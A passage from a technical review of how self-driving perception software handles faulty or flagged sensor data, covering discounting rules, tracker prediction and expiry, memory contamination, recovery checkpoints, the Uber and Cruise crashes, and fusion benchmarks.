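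The gaps simulated in training should resemble the ones that masking will create. Many fusion networks, including *MambaFusion* (2026), train with a whole sensor missing, which prepares them poorly for a gap in one part of a scan. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tested both whole-sensor failures and LiDAR damage confined to the areas around objects. Its method trains a camera-only fallback first, then trains the network to add LiDAR data. This improved detection in both cases, and the paper suggests weighting intact and degraded regions differently as a next step.

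A network can also receive the unknown label directly. In *SSC-Priors*, Martyniuk, Seele and colleagues (2026) modified the input to networks that reconstruct a full 3D scene from a single LiDAR scan. The usual input marks cells as occupied or unknown. They used ray casting to add a third label for cells that a pulse had crossed, which required little more than a wider first layer and improved all four networks they tested. Hu and colleagues had earlier improved an object detector by adding a similar map as an extra input. Neither group tested faulty sensors, but a network could receive a flagged region in the same way, as cells marked unknown.

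### Repairing damaged data

Repair works best when the damage follows a known pattern and much of the original signal remains. Yang and colleagues first classify the damage in a LiDAR scan and then, if the problem is noise, apply a filter that smooths the points while preserving edges. KISS-ICP, a program that estimates the car's movement, had a position error below 0.6% on clean scans. Random background points raised the error to over 80%, and filtering brought it back to the clean level. A neural network for the same task also improved with filtering, but its errors stayed well above normal.

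Removing the few points on a pedestrian would hardly change the estimate of the car's movement, because thousands of points on walls and parked cars also contribute to it, but an object detector needs those few points to detect the pedestrian. The classifier also assigns one label to the whole scan, and it recognised only 90.02% of clean scans as clean.

Repair can also take place inside a detector. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, correct the features, which are the numerical descriptions that a network computes from each sensor's data before combining them. They add small modules to an existing detector and leave the rest of it unchanged. Each module learns a correction:

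repaired features = original features + learned correction.

The correction starts at zero, so the modified detector initially behaves like the original. Training on simulated damage then adjusts the correction to improve detection. At run time, the modules need neither a fault flag nor earlier frames. The table shows the detector's score, out of 100, for finding cars in KITTI recordings.

| Simulated damage | Original detector | With repair |
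|---|---|---|
| None | 85.92 | 86.02 |
| Snow | 34.56 | 54.70 |
| Rain | 41.99 | 62.17 |
| Noise on the points of an object | 82.15 | 83.18 |
| Points cut out of an object | 76.70 | 77.13 |
| Average of all 20 kinds of damage | 73.65 | 77.01 |

The gains are large in simulated rain and snow, which degrade the whole scene, and small for holes in an object. When Thai and colleagues removed all LiDAR points in a test with another detector and dataset, the score fell slightly, from 42.40 to 42.08. They conclude that their method makes better use of the remaining evidence but cannot replace missing evidence.

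Other software fills gaps with a guess based on the surroundings. *FOSCo-Net* predicts what is behind each tree trunk and turns unknown cells into free or occupied ones before the robot plans its route. On a street, a gap surrounded by asphalt most likely contains more asphalt, so a network could fill it with clear road even when a pedestrian is standing there. Repaired and filled-in cells should keep their fault flag. The planner can slow down for a guessed obstacle, but it should not treat guessed free space as trusted evidence.

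### The discounting rule

Discounting requires a way to express doubt. In the evidential grid, which *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) describes, each cell holds three beliefs that add up to 1: occupied, free and unknown. Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence supplies the rule for discounting them. Let m(A) be the belief in A, where A is "occupied" or "free", and let α be the discount rate, from 0 (trust the data fully) to 1 (ignore them). Then

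m'(A) = (1 − α) · m(A)

m'(unknown) = (1 − α) · m(unknown) + α.

Suppose the LiDAR gives a cell in the cluster the beliefs occupied 0.8, free 0.1 and unknown 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.7. The new values are

occupied = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

free = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

unknown = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73.

The belief in "occupied" is still eight times the belief in "free", but most of the belief is now in "unknown". With α = 1, all of the belief would be in "unknown", the same result as masking the data and marking the cell unknown.

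If a grid stores only a probability of occupation, the software cannot down-weight flagged data by multiplying that probability by a weight. For example, multiplying a probability of 0.8 by 0.3 would give 0.24, which implies a 76% chance that the cell is free. The software would then be treating doubt about an obstacle as evidence that the road is clear.

The simplest choice for α is the confidence in the flag. The example flag's 49% confidence gives occupied 0.41, free 0.05 and unknown 0.54. Some papers use α for the opposite quantity, so programmers should check the notation. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) uses it for reliability, so α = 0.7 would leave the cell at occupied 0.56 and unknown 0.37.

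That paper also describes calculating a sensor's reliability from how strongly it conflicts with the others. In a common-cause failure, however, this method would discount the one correct sensor the most.

Discounting changes the result when sensors disagree. Suppose the camera assigns the same cell a belief of 0.6 for free and 0.4 for unknown. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such beliefs, multiplies each belief from one sensor by each belief from the other, drops the products that pair occupied with free, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Without a discount, the combined belief is 0.62 for occupied and 0.31 for free. With α = 0.7, it is 0.11 for occupied, 0.55 for free and 0.34 for unknown. The camera now has more influence, but about a third of the belief is still assigned to unknown, so the planner should not treat the cell as clear.

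Repeated scans can undo the discount. If the software combines five identical discounted scans by the same rule, belief in "occupied" rises from 0.24 to 0.72, which takes half a second at 10 Hz. The rule assumes that each scan is independent evidence, but a reflection in a shop window produces the same false points in every scan. While a flag is active, the software should treat all scans of the flagged region as a single piece of evidence.

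A single discount rate also treats both kinds of error alike. Mud on the LiDAR window mainly casts doubt on reports of free space, while a suspected reflection mainly casts doubt on reports of an object. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) explains contextual discounting, in which a source's reliability depends on what is actually there. The fault type in the flag could determine which reports to down-weight.

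### VG-SAF: discounting inside a driving network

Tao and colleagues' system, VG-SAF, is a network that turns camera images and LiDAR scans directly into a path and down-weights unreliable data. It estimates which data are unreliable, so it does not need a separate fault flag while driving.

1. **Simulated faults.** During training, software damages the sensor data in eight ways for the camera, including mud, glare and motion blur, and five for the LiDAR, including a blocked wedge and false points from dust. The damage mask introduced earlier, written M here, gives the severity at each pixel from 0 to 1.

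2. **Reliability estimates.** One network processes the camera data and another the LiDAR data. Each describes the scene and gives every pixel a value V, which is higher where the data are less reliable. Training compares clean and damaged versions of the same frame and pushes V towards

   V(damaged) = V(clean) · exp(kM).

With k = 3, a destroyed pixel should have a V about 20 times that of a clean one. One part of the LiDAR network uses k = 4.6, which gives a factor of about 100.

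3. **Local gate.** The system groups pixels into larger cells and gives each cell the highest V found in it. It then multiplies the cell's features by

   gate = exp(−ηV),

   where η is a positive number learned in training. If η were 0.5, a cell with V = 1 would keep 61% of its strength and one with V = 6 only 5%.

4. **Trust split.** The system also divides trust between the two sensors. It represents each sensor by the 25th percentile of its V values, so a splash on a small part of the lens hardly affects trust in the whole camera. It converts the two results into shares t that add up to 1, then adjusts each share to

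   trust = 0.15 + 0.7t.

Neither sensor's weight can fall below 0.15 or rise above 0.85. The lower limit preserves useful details, such as a traffic light, that remain in a badly degraded image.

5. **Path.** The system multiplies each cell's features by both the gate and the sensor's trust. It averages the results over each sensor's grid, combines them and predicts four points for the car to drive through. A separate output estimates the uncertainty of the whole path.

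Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Each fault lasted the whole route. They compared it with TransFuser, an established driving network that also combines camera and LiDAR data but does not adjust for data quality. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every collision or traffic offence.

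| Damaged sensor | VG-SAF | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 42.6 | 32.1 |
| LiDAR | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Both | 38.2 | 24.5 |

VG-SAF did better in all three conditions. The size of its lead is less certain, because each condition had only three runs and the scores varied by about 5 to 7 points between runs. VG-SAF was still far from safe. With a damaged camera, it completed 91.2% of the route distance, but offences cut its score roughly in half.

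The comparison lacks two useful baselines. It gives no scores for undamaged sensors, so readers cannot tell how much of the lost performance VG-SAF recovered. It also includes no test of switching off the damaged sensor and driving with the other one. This simpler option might have been competitive, since *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with an uncorrupted one can give worse results than using the uncorrupted one alone.

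A separate experiment measured each mechanism's contribution. With both sensors about half destroyed, the typical error in the predicted path was about 1.3 m without any weighting. The trust split alone reduced it to 0.4 m, and adding the local gate reduced it to 0.3 m. For heavy damage, most of the benefit came from shifting trust between whole sensors. The local gate probably matters more when damage is confined to a small area, because mud-like patches on the camera lowered the camera's trust share by only 0.02, leaving nearly all the correction to the gate.

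The gate is coarse, however, because the LiDAR grid at this stage divides a 32 m by 32 m area into 8 by 8 cells, each 4 m wide. Down-weighting a suspect cluster 1.8 m across would also down-weight everything else in its cell, including a real cyclist beside it. The part of the network that predicts the path also receives no label showing which areas are unknown, so it has to learn from training how to handle the weakened features.

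The system weights each sensor relative to the other, which causes a problem when both are damaged. In the test where both were damaged, the weight on LiDAR data fell sharply as the damage increased, but the weight on camera data kept rising even though the camera was getting worse too. The system also barely reacted to a colour shift in the image, and the gate can no longer identify reliable areas when a sensor's signal is lost completely.

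All the driving tests ran in simulation, with faults from the same catalogue used in training. The researchers did use new routes and some more severe damage, and the experiment on the two mechanisms used generic damage patterns, but real mud or rain may still look different. They did not test other fusion methods designed for damaged sensors, because a fair comparison would have required matching their training and test conditions. *UP-Fuse* (2026), which also reduces the weight of unreliable image features, partly met that requirement by retraining its competitors with the same simulated camera failures. Its task was labelling objects in LiDAR scans, so its results do not show which method drives better.

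### When to mask, when to discount and how wide a margin to take

Masking suits data that contain almost no information about the road, such as pixels covered by mud or laser points on the sensor's own window. It is also reasonable for a suspected ghost once an independent check has confirmed the fault. In both cases, the masked region counts as unknown until another sensor shows that it is free.

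Down-weighting is better than removal when the flag may be wrong or the data are only partly damaged. A single mismatch between camera and LiDAR does not justify deleting a cluster of points, and a scan thinned by rain may still contain real objects. If a detector cannot use weights, the software can approximate down-weighting by using the flagged points to warn of possible obstacles but never to mark space as free. The car will then brake more often for obstacles that aren't there.

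The system should require less evidence to withdraw a "free" label than to dismiss an obstacle, because wrongly withdrawing the label usually only delays the car.

The flagged region needs a margin because its edges are uncertain. *FreeDOM* (2025), a method for removing moving objects from maps, counts a cell as free only if laser pulses have consistently crossed all the cells around it, which adds a margin of 0.2 m when cells are 0.2 m wide. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues, 2024) sets an order of priority for widening regions on a grid. Occupied cells spread over conflicting ones (where sensors disagree), conflicting cells over unknown ones, and unknown cells over free ones. A margin of unknown cells can therefore cover free road but cannot erase an obstacle.

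Schumann and colleagues' planner can route a path through distant conflicting cells, with a penalty, because some disagreements disappear as the car gets closer. It treats conflicting cells within 5 m as occupied. They tested it in a simulator on tasks such as parking and driving through a narrow passage. The car in the running example needs 26.2 m to stop from 50 km/h, so a 5 m threshold would be far too short at that speed.

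A rough formula for the sideways margin adds up the main sources of error:

margin = half a cell + distance × tan(alignment error) + object speed × age of the data.

For a region 30 m away, the margin is 0.1 + 0.52 + 0.3 = 0.92 m if the cells are 0.2 m wide, the alignment error is one degree, the data are 0.2 s old, and a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s. The 0.5 m in the example flag would be enough only if the alignment error were below about 0.2 degrees.

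Too wide a margin around a flagged region can make the car react unnecessarily. Suppose the region ends exactly at the edge of a lane 3.5 m wide, and a car 1.9 m wide is driving down the middle, with 0.8 m of space on that side. A 0.5 m margin leaves the car's path clear, but a 0.92 m margin extends 0.12 m into it, so the car has to move over or slow down even if the region is empty.

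## Filling the gap with predictions from earlier moments

Masking the cluster at 30 m leaves a region without trusted LiDAR data, but the car had good data there a fraction of a second earlier. A carried-forward prediction uses earlier trusted data to estimate where things are now. If the last trusted sweep showed a parked van at 30 m, the van is almost certainly still there. If it showed a cyclist, the cyclist has moved a little, in a direction the software can estimate. These predictions become unreliable within a second or so, and they leave out anything the sensors never detected.

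### How a tracker carries an object forward

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. For each object it stores an estimated position, speed and acceleration, and the uncertainty of each. Between sweeps, it moves the object forward by a time step Δt:

predicted position = position + speed · Δt + ½ · acceleration · Δt².

Each prediction adds uncertainty. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. For a position along a single line, the rule is

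estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error squared) and R is the variance of the measurement.

A fault flag changes the filter's correction step. If the software masks the flagged points, the filter skips the correction and only predicts. If the software discounts them, it raises R, the assumed variance of the measurement error. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 0.34 m. A trusted measurement with a typical error of 0.1 m moves the estimate 92% of the way to the measured position. If the software assumes an error of 1 m because of the flag, the same measurement moves the estimate only 10% of the way.

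Trackers already predict through short gaps, because detectors often miss objects. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes a widely used rule in which the tracker keeps predicting the position of an object that no new detection matches, then deletes it after a fixed number of frames. The same tracker starts a new object with a speed of zero and accepts it only after several matches in a row. An object that came into view just before the fault may therefore have no track, or one that stays still.

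*Immortal Tracker* (2021) found that deleting tracks too early caused almost all the cases in which a tracker gave a known object a new identity and so lost the object's history. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) keeps the predicted paths of unmatched objects in a database, so the tracker can reconnect a reappearing object with its earlier track. It also lets a second camera keep updating the track of an object that the first camera has lost.

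Any error in the estimated speed carries over into the prediction. *RobMOT* (Nagy, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) studied parked cars whose tracks drifted away from the cars' true positions once the cars were out of sight. A detector's boxes around a parked car shift slightly from frame to frame, and the filter treats these shifts as movement. The paper measured the shifts against true positions in the KITTI recordings and added their variance to the measurement variance. The tracks drifted less, and with one detector a standard tracking score rose by 4.8%. The size of the shifts differs between detectors, so engineers have to measure it again whenever they change the detector.

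### How fast the error grows

Suppose the last trusted data gave the position of a car ahead with a typical error of σp = 0.2 m and its speed with a typical error of σv = 0.5 m/s. Its acceleration typically differs from the assumed value by σa = 1 m/s². If these errors are independent and the acceleration error stays constant, the typical position error after t seconds is

error(t) = √(σp² + σv²t² + σa²t⁴/4).

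The table compares this error with a worst case in which the car ahead is travelling at 50 km/h when the data stop and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The worst case allows initial errors of up to 0.4 m and 1 m/s.

| Age of the data | Typical error | Range covering about 95% of cases | Worst case: distance behind the predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.34 m | ±0.69 m | 1.9 m |
| 1 s | 0.73 m | ±1.5 m | 5.4 m |
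| 2 s | 2.2 m | ±4.5 m | 18 m |

The last column is one edge of a reachable set, which contains every place an object could occupy given the limits on its motion. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) computes this set for another vehicle from that vehicle's strongest and weakest possible inputs. The car's main plan accounts for only part of the uncertainty about other vehicles, and only the backup plan, which must always remain safe, uses the reachable set.

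The two approaches diverge because σa = 1 m/s² describes ordinary driving. Drivers do brake at 8 m/s² in emergencies, but that is eight standard deviations from the assumed value, so the formula gives it almost no probability. A planner that relies on the typical error will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in an emergency, but if it relies on the reachable set, it will soon have to treat most of the lane ahead as occupied.

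Extra assumptions make the set smaller. One option is to remove the parts that a vehicle could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, as *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates on a road with a no-passing sign. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates the set from road users' observed movements, which also gives a smaller region than the worst case. The first option does not protect against a driver who overtakes illegally, and the second may fail when a road user moves in a way that has not been observed before.

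### Objects that were never seen

A tracker can carry forward only what the system has already detected. For the rest of the flagged region, earlier data can show at most that the space was empty at the time. That still helps a planner that has to allow for unseen road users, because anything now in a region that was empty half a second ago has entered since. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that tracking hidden areas over time would narrow down where such road users could be.

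Suppose mud blocks a 20° wedge of the LiDAR's sweep. At a range of 30 m, the wedge is

2 × 30 × tan 10° = 10.6 m wide.

A car crossing the wedge at 50 km/h covers the 5.3 m from edge to middle in 0.38 s. After that, an earlier observation that the wedge was empty no longer rules out a car in the middle. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s would take 3.5 s to cover the same distance.

The LiDAR still covers both sides of the wedge, so it may detect a crossing car before it enters, and the tracker can then predict that car's path through the wedge. However, a car that pulls out of a driveway inside the wedge never passes through the visible area. On a straight road, earlier scans also stop covering the ground ahead, because the mud moves with the self-driving car and new ground comes into range already hidden. If the LiDAR's useful range is 100 m and the self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h,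 then 5 s after the blockage begins, the LiDAR has never had a clear view of the ground about 30 m ahead.

The cluster in the running example is easier to deal with. Its flagged region is only 2.8 m wide and has sound data on both sides, so the LiDAR would detect most things that entered it. It could miss anything that comes from the unknown space behind the cluster. Earlier data can't show whether the cluster is real, because a real object that had just appeared would also be absent from that data.

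### When a prediction should expire

The expiry time for a tracked object depends on the largest position error E that the planner can tolerate. Setting error(t) equal to E and solving for t gives

T = √( 2 · [√(σv⁴ + σa²(E² − σp²)) − σv²] ) / σa.

Suppose the planner leaves a 1 m margin around each predicted object, and the true position must fall within that margin about 95% of the time. The margin must then cover two typical errors, so E is 0.5 m. With the values above, T is 0.74 s, measured from the last trusted data, not from the arrival of the flag.

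Empty space needs a separate expiry time,

T_empty = d / v,

where d is the distance to the nearest place from which something could enter unseen and v is the highest speed to expect there. For the middle of the mud-blocked wedge, this is 0.38 s if a car could enter unseen at the edge. Cells closer to the edge expire sooner, so the trusted free area shrinks inwards until none is left.

When a prediction expires, the system should mark the area the object could have reached as unknown. Deleting the track and leaving the cells free would make a real cyclist disappear from the grid because the car had lost sight of them. A fixed frame limit can cause this error. Nagy and colleagues use a better criterion, dropping a track when its position becomes too uncertain. Even then, the software should keep the track's history for a while in case the object reappears.

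In the running example, the fault began 0.2 s before the flag arrived, so the last good sweep is 0.3 s old. The car has another 0.27 s before it must brake. By then the sweep will be 0.57 s old, and a prediction from it will have a typical error of 0.38 m, which is within the limit. A prediction can therefore inform the decision to brake, but it can't cover the stop itself, which takes 3.3 s including reaction time. The car needs new evidence while it slows down.

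### Networks that remember earlier frames

Many neural networks for driving also have a memory, but it stores features in an overhead grid instead of a list of objects. The network shifts the grid from the previous moment to allow for the car's own movement, then merges it with the new one. *OnlineBEV* (2025) repeats this at every frame, so a single stored grid summarises the past. It also uses motion information to align the old features with the new ones. A simpler version that merged separate frames side by side needed 17 frames to perform about as well.

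This kind of memory is useful where the current data are sparse. *DREAM* (2026), which labels the contents of LiDAR scans, gained more from memory at long range, where there are fewer laser points, and its labels stayed stable when objects were partly hidden by others. Damaged data, however, may be incorrect rather than just sparse.

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using memory when the current camera images are damaged. Scores out of 100 measured how well the area the network marked as vehicles overlapped with the true area.

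| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 15.53 |
| Past and current frames, combined by attention | 20.17 |
| Past and current frames, combined recurrently | 22.31 |
| Prediction from past frames only | 30.11 |

Leaving the damaged frame out gave the best result of the four. RESBev itself starts from that prediction and then searches the damaged features for details that fit it:

repaired features = predicted features + α · retrieved details,

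where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network sets for itself. Adding the retrieved details improved the score by about 9%. How much of the lost performance the full method recovered depended on the network behind it. Across five kinds of damage, it raised one network from 9.96 to 29.02, close to its undamaged score of 33.03. It raised another from 15.53 to 32.80, but that network scored 55.70 on clean images.

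The method remained stable over 50 steps in which every frame was damaged and each repaired frame became the memory for the next. In the test of lost frames, the score was 28.33 after one step and 28.43 after 50. At least three of the six cameras were still working in that test, so the result doesn't show that the network can predict 50 steps without any camera input.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor cannot anticipate a car that suddenly drives into the scene. RESBev relies on the current images to detect such a car, but it searches them for details consistent with its prediction, so a new object in a damaged area may be the hardest to recover. RESBev is also slow. On one widely used network, it processed 2.4 frames a second, or one every 0.42 s, which is too long for the car in the running example.

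### When the fault is already in the memory

A fault usually begins before the system flags it, so bad data enter the history used for predictions. Suppose a fault shifts a parked car's measured position by 0.5 m between two sweeps 0.1 s apart, which looks like a speed of 5 m/s. The tracker's filter accepts only part of that speed, but after the software masks the LiDAR data, the tracker keeps moving the car's estimated position at the false speed the filter accepted.

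Stored features have the same weakness. In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a network that draws lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings from six cameras and stored satellite images. They tested it with and without a memory of earlier camera frames, and blacked out some or all of the cameras. The scores are out of 100.

| Cameras lost | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
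| None | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| Front camera | 50.3 | 44.2 |
| Three front cameras | 45.1 | 42.6 |
| All six | 32.9 | 40.1 |

Memory helped as long as some cameras worked but did harm when none did. Kim and colleagues found that this happened because the blacked-out frames had entered the memory and further degraded the camera features, and because the version with memory already relied more on the cameras. The same reversal occurred on a second set of recordings, where the score after losing all the cameras was 30.9 with memory and 46.9 without it.

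One remedy is to check each frame before storing it. *RCT-AD* (Dey, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives every frame a reliability score based on the detector's confidence, agreement with the previous frame, image quality and two other measures. Only frames that score at least 0.85 go into the memory, which holds up to six. The network blends a less reliable frame with the most reliable stored one. When the memory is full, the system removes old and unreliable entries first.

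On a standard detection score, the network reached 48.1 with an unfiltered memory, 52.0 with the reliability check but no memory, and 55.6 with both. An unfiltered memory was therefore worse than none. These tests used ordinary driving recordings without deliberate faults. The reliability check gives each frame a single score, which a mud patch on one camera might barely lower. A phantom object that the detector reports with high confidence could raise the score, and a real pedestrian who has just appeared reduces the agreement with the previous frame. A fault flag could make the check local by blocking only the flagged cells from entering the memory.

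Blocking new data doesn't remove what has already got in. If D is the longest time that a fault can go undetected, the system has to restart from a state recorded at least D before the flag arrived. It can then replay the sound data recorded since then, including camera and radar measurements, and leave out the flagged part. For an object that only the faulty sensor covered, the time left for using the prediction is

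usable time = T − D.

If a prediction stays valid for T = 0.74 s and the system takes 0.3 s to detect the fault, the prediction can be used for the remaining 0.44 s. If detection takes longer than 0.74 s, the prediction expires before the system detects the fault.

### Checkpoints in robotic vehicles

Researchers have tested this kind of restart on drones and small ground robots under attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presents DeLorean, a system that protects a vehicle's estimate of its own position and movement.

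1. During normal operation, DeLorean records the vehicle's state in time windows of 15 to 18.5 s, depending on the vehicle. It keeps the last complete window while it records the next.
2. When an attack detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window and identifies the sensors under attack.
3. It starts from the last state in the previous window and uses a model of the vehicle, together with the commands sent to the motors, to calculate what has happened since.
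4. It uses the calculated values only in place of the attacked sensors and keeps the live measurements from the others.

The researchers chose the window length by measuring how long a subtle attack could go undetected. This was 15 to 18 s for false GPS data and under 3.3 s for an attack on all the sensors at once.

Across four real and two simulated vehicles, DeLorean recovered in 93% of cases. In simulation, it completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack, 88% with four and 82% with all five. An earlier method stops using every sensor after an alarm. With one type under attack, that method completed 90% of missions and lengthened them by 14.5%, while DeLorean completed all of them and lengthened them by only 2.4% because it identified which data were still good. With all five types under attack, both methods completed 82%.

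The windows don't guarantee a clean restart. In one test, an attack with a slowly growing error began 10 s into a flight, and the detector flagged it at 25 s. By then the end of the saved window was contaminated, and the drone had strayed 3.28 m. DeLorean still recovered because the error was small. Restarting from a state older than the full detection delay would have avoided the contamination but required a longer prediction.

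*SpecGuard* (2024), which shares two authors with the DeLorean paper, also found that it helps to rebuild the state from history. Under attack, this approach had a mean squared position error of 3.25, compared with 10.33 for a network that filters out the noise and 18.91 for ordinary sensor fusion.

These results don't carry over directly to a car in traffic. Dash and colleagues counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination, which is almost three lane widths. They simulated the attacks in software and left out obstacles. Most importantly, a vehicle has a record of its own motor commands but not those of other road users. With the error values used above, a prediction of another car's position 15 s ahead would typically be off by more than 110 m. The method could help a self-driving car keep track of its own movement, but it provides little information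 about what is in a flagged region.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The entries below come from a timeline of the system's calculations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

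| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path |
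| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had measurements of a person moving steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but it kept predicting that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane. The car was 74 m away at 3.9 s before impact, and with the reaction time and braking rate of the running example, it could have stopped in about 50 m.

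The crash shows the danger of tying an object's history to its label. The history was first lost when the LiDAR took over from the radar with a different classification. A fault flag that makes a tracker switch sensors could cause the same loss, so the tracker has to keep the object's history through the switch. Uber later changed its software to keep the history after a reclassification.

The system reported no sensor failure, so the crash is not evidence about driving with faulty sensors. Keeping the history might not have prevented the death, because the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and held back braking for one second after recognising an emergency. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

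### The Cruise collision with a bus

Five years later, a prediction that the software kept for too long contributed to a minor crash. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. The impact speed was about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report, which cited the company. Cruise updated the software on all 300 affected systems two days after the collision.

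The car's sensors could directly measure that the visible rear section was slowing. A prediction about the hidden section should not have outweighed that measurement, especially since the two sections were joined. Likewise, if trusted data from the edge of a flagged region contradict the prediction for that region, the planner should follow the data.

As in Tempe, the sensors were not faulty, and one rare collision does not show how often such predictions fail. The filing also doesn't give the prediction's exact age. It states only that the fault could occur when a bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. With an expiry time of under a second, the car might have discarded the prediction before it mattered. A reachable set for the hidden section would have included, from the start, the possibility that the bus was braking.

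## Relying on the remaining sensors

Predictions from earlier data expire before the car in the running example can stop, so it also needs fresh measurements of the flagged region. Its camera and radar are still producing data. They can stand in for the LiDAR only if they cover that region, the fusion software works without the LiDAR data, and whatever caused the fault has not degraded them too.

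### What covers the flagged region

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the cameras, LiDAR and radar on its cars each cover the full circle around the vehicle. Individual sensors still have blind areas. Yu, Tao and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that a roof LiDAR cannot reach the ground close to the car, so designers mount cameras lower down to cover it. These cameras get dirty easily, and if mud blocks one, the roof LiDAR cannot cover that area instead. Waymo adds short-range LiDARs that overlap with the cameras and measure distances to within centimetres near pedestrians and opening car doors.

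Coverage also depends on range. The table uses illustrative resolutions to show how much detail three sensors would capture of a pedestrian 0.5 m wide.

| Sensor | At 30 m | At 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, 64 pixels per degree | 61 pixels across | 12 pixels across |
| LiDAR, one pulse every 0.2° | About 5 pulses across | About 1 pulse across |
| Radar, resolution of 1° | Resolves 0.5 m sideways | Resolves 2.6 m sideways |

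At 150 m, the radar can detect an object but may not be able to identify its lane. A coverage map for the car should therefore record what size of object each sensor can detect in each direction and at each distance.

Some information comes from only one type of sensor.

| Flagged sensor | What the others still supply | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Range and speed from radar, object types and lane markings from cameras | Precise shape and position, and most of the evidence that space is free |
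| Camera | Shape and position from LiDAR, speed from radar | Colours of traffic lights and brake lights, lettering on signs |
| Radar | Shape and position from LiDAR, object types from cameras | Direct measurement of speed, and much of the view in fog |

LiDAR can measure the position of a traffic light but cannot read its colour. If the flagged region of a camera image covers the light, a second camera with an overlapping view may still show it. Without one, the car has to treat the signal as unknown, even if it can measure the rest of the junction well.

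Replacing LiDAR with a camera has a different weakness, because a camera measures distance only indirectly. One method uses the angle θ between the horizon and the point where an object touches the road. For a camera at height h above a flat road,

distance = h / tan θ.

If the camera height h is 1.5 m, an object 30 m away touches the road 2.9° below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by 1° under braking and the software does not correct for it, it will measure the angle as 1.9° and calculate a distance of 46 m. Another method estimates distance from how objects shift in the image as the car moves, but this shift is smallest straight ahead, where the cluster is.

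Radar can supply the missing distance. If the camera shows a van in the lane and the radar detects an echo at 30 m in the same direction, the car has good reason to brake regardless of the LiDAR flag. Getting no echo is less informative, because a pedestrian reflects much less radar energy than a van.

### Why fusion can fail when one sensor drops out

The fusion software may be unable to use the cameras alone, even when they fully cover the flagged region. Yu and colleagues showed this in 2023 by simulating sensor failures in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from six cameras and a LiDAR. The modified recordings, called nuScenes-R, became a standard test.

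Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of that figure over ten classes of object and four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m). An mAP of 40 therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 40% of the objects. At the loosest limit, a detection can be up to 4 m off and still count as correct, which is more than the 3.8 m that the car in the running example has to spare.

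The table gives the mAP of four networks from the benchmark. In the third column of scores, the LiDAR covers only the 120° in front of the car.

| Network | Intact data | No LiDAR | Front LiDAR only | Front camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 56.8 | 0 | 15.6 | Unaffected |
| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.9 | Unaffected | Unaffected | 3.3 |
| MVX-Net (both) | 61.0 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
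| TransFusion (both) | 66.9 | 0 | 20.3 | 64.4 |

Without LiDAR, both fusion networks detected nothing, although all six cameras were working. DETR3D scored 34.9 with the same images. TransFusion relied little on its cameras, losing only 2.5 points when five of the six failed.

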